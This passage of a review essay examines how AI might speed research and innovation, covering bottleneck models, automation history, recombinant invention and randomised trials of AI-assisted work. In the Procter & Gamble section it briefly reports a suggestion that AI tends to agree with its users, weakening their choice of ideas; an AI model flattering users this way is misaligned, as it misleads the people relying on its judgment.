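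This example is weaker than it looks, because either a low theta or a small role for arithmetic could explain it. If matrix inversion made up 2% of the work and theta were zero, a trillionfold improvement would still raise the pace only about 1.7 times. The example also doesn't show which tasks machines will do next. Generative AI can at least attempt to choose a hypothesis, which a calculator could not do.

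The share of income that goes to computers is a better test. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of income on it as it got cheaper. In US private business, that share rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although firms use vastly more computing power. This is what we would expect if the elasticity of substitution were below one. The evidence covers the whole economy, though, and research is only a small part of it.

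Economists who model AI-driven growth usually choose an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, which corresponds to theta between −1 and −0.5, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Estimates for AI research itself vary much more. Some find that computing power and researchers cannot replace each other at all, others that they are good substitutes. So −1 is a reasonable central value for research in general, but it is less reliable for AI research, the field whose speed matters most in models of an intelligence explosion.

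### Why mathematics and drug development should respond differently

Pure mathematicians work almost entirely by thinking, reading and writing, while drug developers also have to grow cells, dose animals and wait to see whether patients get better. Jones therefore expects highly capable AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

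The formula can give very different limits for different fields. Suppose AI could eventually do 98% of the work in mathematics, measured by cost, but only 40% of the work in developing a drug. With theta at −1, the limits would be 2,500 times for mathematics and 2.8 times for drugs. These shares are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Doubling the remaining 2% in mathematics would cut its limit to a quarter. Jones cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a huge advance on one important task that has not by itself made drug design much faster.

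AI research lies somewhere between the two. Much of it is coding and reasoning, but Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and computing power for experiments and training as possible bottlenecks. If companies run many more AI agents while computing power for experiments grows slowly, each additional agent adds less.

Jones suggests measuring the shares directly, by splitting real research projects into tasks and testing AI on each one. PaperBench, a 2025 test, did something close to this for machine learning by dividing the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system at the time could do 21% of them. The result is dated, but the method still works. It also avoids a problem with most benchmarks, which report the percentage of questions a model gets right. Because that percentage is an arithmetic mean, it overstates how well AI does work in which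 one wrong step spoils the result. Laboratories respond to this risk by adding checks, which add to people's work until AI can do them reliably.

Just as slow tasks limit progress within a field, slow fields limit progress overall, which Jones calls the "double bottleneck" problem. Someone cured of heart disease can still get dementia, so life expectancy depends on progress against many diseases. If research became ten times as fast in half of all fields and stayed the same in the other half, and the harmonic mean applied again, overall progress would be only 1.8 times as fast.

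### What past automation suggests about AI

The model shows what happens once AI has taken over a given share of tasks, but not how long that takes. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) address the timing in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by looking at how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. They treat the output of US private business as a bundle of complementary tasks, and assume that firms move a task from people to machines as soon as machines become cheaper. The switch adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine improves much faster than a person doing the same job would have.

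Official statistics don't record how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and to judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Between those years, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

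Jones and Tonetti also asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no further tasks. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they find that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and output would have depended more and more on the remaining ones. On this account, most of the growth in that period came from machines taking over more tasks.

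Jones and Tonetti's March estimate that automation contributed 87% of growth differs from their earlier ones. In January they put the share at 134%, which is possible because the other sources of growth came out negative. In February, at a seminar summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they put it at around half. Much of the change between January and March comes from the elasticity, which they lowered from 0.5 to 0.3 to fit a survey of earlier estimates.

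The results depend even more on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast machines took over tasks. Jones and Tonetti checked what would happen if the true speed were half what ChatGPT reported. The minimum by which machines' yearly improvement must have exceeded people's then falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that automation was behind most growth. Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their January results and plan to repeat the exercise many times. Until someone checks the estimates against historical records, it is safer to say that automation was probably a large source of past growth than to rely on a percentage.

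### Forty years of slow acceleration

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over tasks in both production and research. This feedback loop speeds up growth, but in the January version, output per person is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been at the initial growth rate.

When tasks are complementary, even infinite productivity in a few of them raises output only a little. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise output by about 2%. If AI did half of all paid work with infinite productivity, including everything a remote worker can do, output would rise by 50%. At an elasticity of 0.3, it would rise by only 18%. These calculations hold the other tasks fixed, so they leave out the second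 gain in Benjamin Jones's model, which comes from moving the freed money to the slow tasks. Even without that gain, a 50% rise spread over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth.

The January paper also includes a case in which AI gives research productivity a one-time 25% increase on top of the historical trend. Output is then 22% higher after twenty years instead of 4%. Jones and Tonetti say the 25% is somewhat arbitrary, but the case shows that the slow projection depends on AI being no better for research than earlier machines were.

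The paper has changed since then, and the later versions cover a much wider range of futures:

| Version | Elasticity | If AI continues the historical pattern | If all machines improve as computers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | Output 19% above trend in 2060 | Not included |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | Output 13% above trend in 2060; growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Growth near 10% a year by 2040; infinite income before 2060 if machines can do every task |

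An even later version uses an elasticity of 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones. In that version's fastest case, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", the economy is growing 13% a year by 2040.

The title's claim that weak links "tame" the growth explosion holds in the historical case. In the computer case, they delay the explosion by about forty years from the model's starting date of 2020. Machines in the computer industry have improved about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, compared with 3.6 points in private business as a whole. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which of these records AI will resemble. AI runs on computers, but for the faster record to apply across the economy, it would have to do nursing and plumbing as well as calculation.

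### Whether the slow tasks run out

Davidson and colleagues reply that AI may take over new tasks fast enough to make up for bottlenecks. The argument works because people whose old tasks have been automated can concentrate on the tasks that are left, which raises the limit on the pace of research. With theta at −1 and perfect machines, halving the share of tasks that people do quadruples that limit.

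The two sides disagree about the speed of that rise. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks done by humans takes about 40 years to halve. If AI took over 20% of the remaining tasks every year, the share would halve in about three years, and the limit would quadruple with each halving. But a constant rate gives only steady growth, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. For growth to keep accelerating, AI must take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or take over all of them.

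Jones and Tonetti accept this mechanism, which drives the acceleration in their projections. To get a slow acceleration, they have to assume that theta is well below zero and that AI will take over people's remaining tasks at roughly the pace of automation over the past seventy years. Davidson and colleagues have to assume a far faster pace that continues even when AI reaches tasks that are hard to automate, such as running a clinical trial or getting a new factory approved. Research may also create new tasks for people as AI takes over old ones. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Benjamin Jones's paper, notes that computers transformed important calculations in particle physics, but people kept doing a large share of the important research tasks.

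Bayesian Investor goes further than Davidson and colleagues, arguing that the elasticity will stop mattering because human labour will no longer be the weak link. The blogger expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, limited by factors such as energy. The post's best point is that the data series Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from generative AI. But the forecast relies on the length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer, and it assumes that physical work will follow the same curve.

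Some tasks may also stay with people for good, perhaps because customers want a person to do them. In the March version, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over all but 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. Yet in the historical case, the next 75 years look the same as they would with full automation. The ceiling on output can also be high. If machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well and people did the rest, output would be about 3.6 times as high at an elasticity of 0.3, and 20 times as high at 0.5.

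## Whether AI can originate knowledge or only recombine it

People who expect some research tasks to stay human usually think first of coming up with new ideas. Generative AI learns from what people have already recorded, so it may seem able only to recombine existing knowledge. How much this limits AI depends on how much of human invention is also recombination.

### Invention as search

Many economists think that most new knowledge recombines existing ideas. Martin Weitzman (1998) compared ideas to plants that a breeder crosses to get new varieties, which the breeder can then cross again. He gave the example of Thomas Edison, who thought of lighting homes with electricity by combining his light bulb with the way gas companies already piped fuel to houses. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds the example of the Hubble Space Telescope. Its first images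 were blurred, so scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which later helped doctors detect disease early.

If invention is combination, there is no shortage of material. Somebody with three ideas can use each alone, in three different pairs, or all together, which makes seven possibilities. With N ideas there are 2^N − 1, so each additional idea roughly doubles the number. Suppose a researcher examines one possibility a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year:

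| Ideas | Possible combinations | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 2 days |
| 20 | about 1 million | 9 years |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 9,000 years |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 9 million years |

A set of 100 ideas can be combined in so many ways that everyone in the world, each examining one combination a second without sleep, would need about 5 trillion years to get through them all. Researchers therefore have to ignore almost all the combinations and still choose the right ones to examine.

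Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, build an ideas production function on this count. With A existing ideas, the number of combinations a research team effectively searches is:

combinations searched = ((2^A)^phi − 1) ÷ phi

Phi is roughly the percentage by which the search grows when the number of possible combinations grows by 1%. As phi approaches zero, the formula simplifies to 0.69 × A, where A is the number of existing ideas. A team with 100 ideas searches about 69 combinations, and a team with 200 searches about 139, so new ideas arrive in proportion to the existing stock and growth is steady.

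With phi at 0.05, the same two teams would search 620 and about 20,500 combinations. If discoveries kept pace with a search that expanded like this, growth would soon explode. Agrawal and colleagues note that models of combinatorial search easily produce explosive growth. They deliberately rule it out because countries have found even small increases in long-run growth hard to achieve. They would call a doubling from 2% to 4% a year transformational. Their model is therefore not evidence against explosive growth. Whether growth would explode depends on how far AI raises phi, which nobody has measured.

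### Where judgment comes in

*AI in Science* divides research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to carry it out, and testing the design. For a drug, the question might be how to block a faulty protein, the idea a family of molecules that could do it, and the design one particular molecule. The paper models scientific productivity as the product of productivity at the four stages, so a tenfold gain at one stage gives a tenfold gain overall, much more than if the stages were combined by a harmonic mean. Using an earlier model in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) were more cautious, warning that better predictions may bring little unless laboratories also invest heavily in testing.

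AI has helped most with design. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, looks for problems with a huge number of candidates, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Searching a known family of molecules fits this description, but finding a new family usually doesn't. Richard Robson shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for thinking of porous materials in which metal ions link molecules together. He got the idea by combining the structure of diamond with the attraction between ions and molecules. AI can now rank members of this family, but there were no earlier successes to learn from when he thought of it.

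AI can also help find questions. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) knew that a defendant's appearance predicted whether a US judge would order detention before trial, but not which features mattered. Their algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people who compared each pair of photographs noticed that the altered faces were better groomed and fuller. Grooming is easy to guess, but a researcher looking through thousands of photographs would probably have missed the fuller faces. People had to put the algorithm's pattern into words, although today's models can describe photographs too.

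Agrawal and colleagues think the hardest stage for AI is having the idea. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the reasoning involved abduction. A scientist sees a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. This procedure does not supply the hypothesis itself. In a 1952 letter discussed in *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), Einstein similarly wrote that no logical path leads from experience to basic principles, and that scientists reach them by an intuitive jump.

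Agrawal and colleagues assume that people will remain better at such jumps for about ten years, but they give little support for this. They cite Einstein's account of thinking in images before words, which suggests that a model trained on language might miss something. But Einstein also called this "combinatory play" the essential feature of productive thought, which supports the recombination view. Agrawal and colleagues concede that neural networks may learn skills that people cannot write down as rules. Their example of abduction is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three cases. The best AI systems' scores rose from about 9% to 87.5% on the original version during 2024. On a harder version, they rose from low single digits to 54% by January 2026, compared with 60% for the average person.

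*The Socratic PAUSE* makes a different argument for keeping people involved. It accepts that AI now contributes to every step of discovery, including the jump, but maintains that a person must still be accountable for deciding what a result means and whether to rely on it. This argument would hold even if AI had better ideas than any scientist.

### The burden of knowledge

People can only combine ideas they know. Ideas may get harder to find partly because researchers have more to learn first, which Benjamin Jones (2009) called the "burden of knowledge". They respond by studying longer and specialising more, so each masters a shrinking share of existing knowledge.

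Specialisation limits recombination more than it seems to. A researcher who has mastered a tenth of a field can see only about a hundredth of the possible pairs of ideas in it. Ten researchers who divide the field between them know all of it, but still see only about a tenth of the pairs. For the rest, the two ideas are in different people's heads. Those people can talk to each other, but first they need a reason to think the conversation will be useful.

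On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith expects AI to remove this burden and bring a golden age of science. Because AI can read the whole literature, it can apply methods from one field to problems in another. He thinks it already does this regularly in mathematics. He also cites a paper by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who estimate that the expansion of US research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%, because the most able people had gone into research first. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows, which is another reason beta could be lower for AI than for people.

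Theorising is usually the short part of the cycle by Smith's own account, so his claim that AI will practically eliminate the "theory bottleneck" matters less than it seems to. Max Planck needed a couple of years to explain the spectrum of light from hot objects, and Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data. Saving those years helps, but collecting the data often took much longer. Smith also acknowledges that AI has improved more slowly at open-ended conceptual work than at other tasks, and that people may still have to do some of it, though he doubts this will last long.

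Firms may not use the distant ideas that AI makes accessible. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but earn more when they work. AI helps most with these, so at first firms try more distant combinations. But AI helps their competitors too, so a new product has less time to earn money before a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the research tasks, firms go back to small, quick improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because firms make so many of these improvements, or its growth may rise and then fall.

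Joshua Gans (2025) models AI as filling gaps between things people already know, and finds the opposite order from Bazzichi and colleagues. Weak AI makes familiar territory easier to work in, so scientists stay there, and only very capable AI leads them to go further. The results differ because Gans focuses mainly on what AI makes easy, while Bazzichi and colleagues focus on competition. Neither model has been fitted to data well enough to show which effect is stronger.

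A person might still be needed to choose among the combinations AI can produce. *Human agents, generative AI, and innovation*, by Pedota, Cicala and Basti, treats a model as a mixture of many possible characters, such as a poet or a materials engineer, which different prompts bring out. If three characters are equally likely to answer, and their chances of a very creative answer are 1%, 2% and 9%, the model gives one 4% of the time when nobody chooses a character and 9% when somebody picks the third. The mathematics is sound, since an average can't exceed the largest number in it, but it doesn't require a human to pick the character.

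### The library of 1875

Sceptics of AI-led discovery often imagine training the best possible model on everything people knew in 1875. It would have Maxwell's equations, thermodynamics and the periodic table, and it could probably suggest better steam engines and telegraphs. But it would lack the physics behind the transistor, which arrived in 1947, because nobody had yet discovered the electron and quantum theory was decades away. It would also learn the period's mistakes, such as physicists' assumption that time was absolute and many doctors' belief that bad air caused disease.

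This is a good argument that reading is not enough, but it applies to people as well. A brilliant physicist who spent a lifetime in an 1875 library would not have found the electron either. J. J. Thomson identified it in 1897 by experimenting with rays in a glass tube, and he succeeded partly because he could pump out more of the air than earlier experimenters had. An AI system that could request experiments, study the results and request more would not be limited to reading, but slow physical tasks, such as building better vacuum pumps, would still hold it back as they do people.

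The transistor is therefore a poor test of whether AI can originate ideas, because the necessary observations were missing. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests a better test: give an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and see whether it discovers special relativity. Hassabis has proposed a similar test with a model whose knowledge stops in 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. In both cases, much of the evidence already existed and somebody had to work out what it meant.

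Researchers have begun to build models for such tests, but the models are small. *Introducing talkie* presents one with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on English text from before 1931. Its developers planned a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a model trained on text up to 1900 has only 3.3 billion. Old text is scarce, and the modern text that makes current models capable also contains the discoveries being tested. A small historical model may therefore fail to find relativity because it hasn't learned enough physics, while a modern model that succeeds may be recalling its training text.

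*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes putting AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws to see whether they can invent simple theories there. If a system did well in these worlds but found nothing comparable in the real world, that would suggest that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated, or too hard to test, for anybody to find easily. However, a designer has to write the hidden laws and may choose ones that resemble known physics.

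The best evidence on whether AI can originate knowledge would come from questions nobody has answered. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends recording in advance what the system knows and what people contribute, then checking the result independently. It also sensibly counts a system's work as original if it makes a non-trivial contribution that changes what people can predict, explain or do. By that standard, an AI proof of a long-open mathematical problem is original even if every step uses a known method. But mathematicians don't need new observations, so AI can meet this standard most easily in their field.

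In the empirical sciences, AI seems better at prediction than at explanation. *EurekaBench* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 26 long research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics, where they could run repeated experiments before proposing a mechanism. The agents predicted more accurately than human scientists, but fell well short on the 306 scientific insights that the right mechanisms should support. They tended to focus too much on accuracy, which fits Hassabis's conditions, since accuracy is a clear measure of success and insight isn't. The gap may narrow if developers learn to reward explanation, though a list of insights drawn up by experts could also undervalue an explanation they did not expect.

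### Learning from its own output

Even if AI can produce new knowledge, its widespread use could damage the sources it learns from, for example when models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some unusual phenomenon, and each new model learns from a thousand documents written by the last one. Even if the last model mentions the phenomenon at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the thousand documents mentions it, leaving the next model no way to learn about it. Real training sets are vastly larger, but so is the number of rare things in them.

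Developers can limit this by keeping original human material in the training data and by checking what models produce against something outside the models. A computer-verified proof or a laboratory measurement adds information whether a person or a model wrote it up. The danger is greatest where checks are slow or expensive and people are tempted to rely on an AI's opinion instead.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes an "automation trap" in product development, in which a company uses AI to suggest products, screen them and play the customers who try them out. Each tool may be accurate by itself while the company gradually loses touch with what real people want. In one experiment the paper cites, people bought less of a product as its price rose, but when GPT-4 played the shoppers, demand stayed flat or rose. The model treated a high price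 as a sign of a premium setting. Telling it that the experimenters were varying the price made the simulation more accurate, but only someone with the human results could have known that the simulation needed correcting.

The trap is part of the "human bottleneck" framework, which sorts obstacles to innovation by cause because AI relieves some and worsens others. Companies receive more customer reviews than anyone can read, and AI can turn them into lists of customer needs about as well as professional analysts can. But AI also produces more ideas than managers can assess carefully, and tired managers fall back on familiar ones.

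De Freitas and colleagues think that AI trained on language cannot identify needs that nobody has put into words. Few people in 2006 could have asked for a touchscreen phone operated by swiping. Many of the most original products come from "lead users", whose needs are so extreme that they build their own solutions. The researchers think that more computing power will not overcome this limit, and that companies must watch people struggle with existing products.

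That argument is convincing for a model that only reads, but less so for AI that can watch people use products, with their permission. Their paper also contains a more hopeful possibility. AI tools now let people without engineering training build working software, so a nurse or a farmer with an unusual problem can try to solve it themselves. Finished products could then enter the innovation loop to meet needs that never reached a company's researchers.

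### When people stop learning

Loss of skill is harder to fix in this way. De Freitas and colleagues worry that junior staff will miss the routine work through which their seniors learned to judge ideas, and that nobody will notice until a new kind of problem arrives. In models with slow tasks, this could reduce output substantially. If machines did everything else infinitely well, output would be proportional to how well people did the remaining tasks, so a 10% loss of skill would reduce output by 10%, however few tasks people still had.

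Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) have modelled how the loss could reinforce itself. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a reply to their paper, explains the mechanism with the example of a doctor who works through a difficult case. This helps the patient and adds a little to what the medical profession knows. The doctor does all the work, but other doctors share the benefit of that added knowledge, so people make too little effort even without AI. Accurate AI advice reduces the need to think the case through. Less effort means less shared knowledge, which makes further human effort less productive and eventually makes the AI's advice worse too.

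How far this goes depends on how strongly people react. In a simple case, shared knowledge fades at a constant rate and AI halves the effort people would otherwise put into replacing it. If effort doesn't depend on the stock of shared knowledge, the stock eventually halves. If every 1% fall in the stock also cuts effort by 0.5%, the stock falls to a quarter of its old level. If the cut is 0.8%, the stock falls to about 3%, and if it is 1%, the stock disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find a complete collapse only when AI is very accurate and human effort responds strongly. *Cognitive Commons* complains that summaries often leave out this condition.

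The model also assumes that AI answers the immediate question without adding to shared knowledge. That may be true of a private consultation, but scientists who use AI usually publish their findings, and their careers depend on it. A hospital could likewise record what its AI system learned from each case, if privacy rules allowed. But published results are only part of what scientists know. Agrawal and colleagues fear that if AI takes over abduction as well, scientists may understand only fragments of the theories they rely on.

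Some early evidence suggests that effort need not fall. When AlphaFold made protein structures much easier to predict, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret the predictions, according to Cavalli (2024), cited by Agrawal and colleagues. However, a system that also interpreted its own predictions might leave biologists with less to do.

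## Controlled experiments on people who innovate with AI

Hiring at biology laboratories is only indirect evidence of how AI changes the way people work. Randomised trials give more direct evidence, because researchers randomly choose who may use AI. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in their results can be attributed to the AI. Such trials have covered several steps of the innovation loop, from thinking up products to running a start-up, but most measured only one step, over a day to a few months.

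### Proposing ideas

Anyone looking for a new product cares more about the best idea than the average one, because bad ideas are easy to discard. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on both measures. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 50 American MBA students had proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of their ideas at random. In May 2023 they gave GPT-4 the same assignment and collected 200 more ideas. For half of these, they first showed it six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product.

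On a scale from 0 to 100%, average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples, and 49.3% when it was given examples. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data, was 3 to 9 points for GPT-4's lead over the students without examples and 6 to 12 points with them. GPT-4's lead was much larger among the best-rated ideas, where it produced 35 of the top 40. Better writing doesn't explain its lead, because ratings hardly changed when an AI rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style.

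GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the students', however. Terwiesch and colleagues used software to measure how similar in meaning the ideas in each set were, and turned this into a diversity score. The students scored 0.77 and GPT-4 less than 0.59. Data from three earlier studies showed the same weakness. The lack of variety mattered little in this market, because the student ideas least like anything GPT-4 proposed also tended to be the ones people least wanted to buy. But the students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median for both purchase intent and novelty. GPT-4's lead came from products that people wanted but did not find especially new.

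Some remedies worked. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.76, which is statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. Asking a model to write as a series of randomly generated characters, such as a nursing student on night shifts, did almost as well. Telling a model to make its ideas bolder backfired. In many cases the model only added a scent to the product.

Companies can also ask AI for more ideas, since each one costs almost nothing. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea was in meaning from the nearest AI idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous, because ten times as many ideas reduced the distance by only about an eighth. The student idea that was hardest to match remained almost as far from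 the nearest AI idea as before.

These ratings measure what people say they would buy after reading a short description of a cheap product, which probably favours familiar products. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment closer to real product development. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on problems from their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, and a lottery decided who could use a tool built on GPT-4. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing which group they came from. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports quality in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI:

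| Group | Gain in quality | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal to about the 64th percentile. One person with AI did at least about as well as two people without it. It is less clear whether AI helps people who already have a partner, since the difference between pairs with and without AI could easily be due to chance. Pairs with AI were the only group clearly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a proposal in the top 10%.

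AI also broadened the solutions that specialists proposed. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. This is some direct evidence that AI can ease the burden of knowledge, although both kinds of specialist already worked for the same company on the same products.

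Everyone had to write down five ideas and develop one. People with AI chose their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice. If the five ideas are random draws from a bell curve, and people who miss the best one choose at random among the rest, the drop from 50% to 37% lowers the quality of the chosen idea by about a fifth of a standard deviation. AI improved the ideas by more than enough to make up for this. To explain the worse choices, *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that AI tends to agree with its users, and that people may understand an idea less well when they have not worked it out themselves.

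The judges may have rewarded length as well as quality. People with AI submitted more than twice as many words, and many kept over three quarters of the AI's sentences.

### Feedback on drafts

Scientists get much of their criticism informally from colleagues, and those without well-connected colleagues get less of it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues tested whether AI could fill the gap. They randomly selected half of 31,020 papers posted on the preprint site arXiv in the first half of 2024 and emailed each paper's authors a link to AI-written comments, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors received no email.

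Over the next month, authors posted 0.044 revised versions per paper in the group that received feedback and 0.039 in the other group. That is a 12.55% increase, but it amounts to five more revisions per thousand papers, or about 80 across the 15,542 papers in the feedback group. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Many recipients probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

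The response came mainly from authors who probably had less access to criticism. Revisions rose by about 20% among authors outside English-speaking countries, those early in their careers and those with less-cited work. The estimates for their counterparts were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, but the pattern is consistent and plausible.

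Some authors may have revised because the email reminded them of the paper. Wang and colleagues sent the control group no email because they expected people to treat one without feedback as spam. The feedback itself may also have had an effect, since authors who received it used AI slightly more in their later papers and their revisions leaned towards substance over wording, though the evidence for this second difference was only suggestive. The trial counted revisions, which do not always improve a paper.

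### Laboratory work

In one experiment, AI made no detectable difference to whether beginners completed a set of core laboratory tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through a series of biology tasks on their own. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

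The trial had so few successes that the data are consistent with AI dividing the success rate by four, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion, though they may have helped modestly along the way. Models of that period did very well on written biology tests, so such scores are a poor guide to how much AI helps a beginner with physical work. The trial did not test trained scientists, who already have the manual skills that the beginners lacked.

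### Writing software

The best-known trial in this field found that AI slowed experienced programmers down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who contributed to large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

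Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

Earlier trials had found large gains, but on different work or with looser measures. In one, programmers took 56% less time to build a very basic web server, a task that probably appears many times in AI models' training data. Others counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise when people write longer code or split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before the coin flip. But their programmers had worked on the same projects for five years on average, and those projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code. The researchers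 warned that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or later models.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed still matters because estimates of recursive self-improvement often rely on the speed-ups that engineers at AI companies report. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, rely on such reports to estimate how much each gain in AI capability speeds up AI research.

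METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

METR does not trust these figures, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

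Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

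The first trial may have had the same problem. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post by one of its participants, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The effect may also appear in the data from the second trial. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten most. AI would presumably have sped up the tasks they never submitted even more.

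### Running a company

A company can use AI at many steps and gain little if it picks the wrong ones. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026) call this the mapping problem and study it in *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All the firms received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to use them. Randomly chosen firms also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

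The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for staff did not change. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a start-up that automated its classification, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring technical staff. Its revenue rose from zero to $40,000 during the programme.

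Of these trials, this one comes closest to measuring a whole business, but both groups had AI, so it measures the value of knowing where to use it. Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so roughly the top fifty firms account for much of the difference, and a few unusual successes could greatly change the figure of 1.9. Some of the additional revenue may also have come from other companies' customers, which helps the firm more than the economy.

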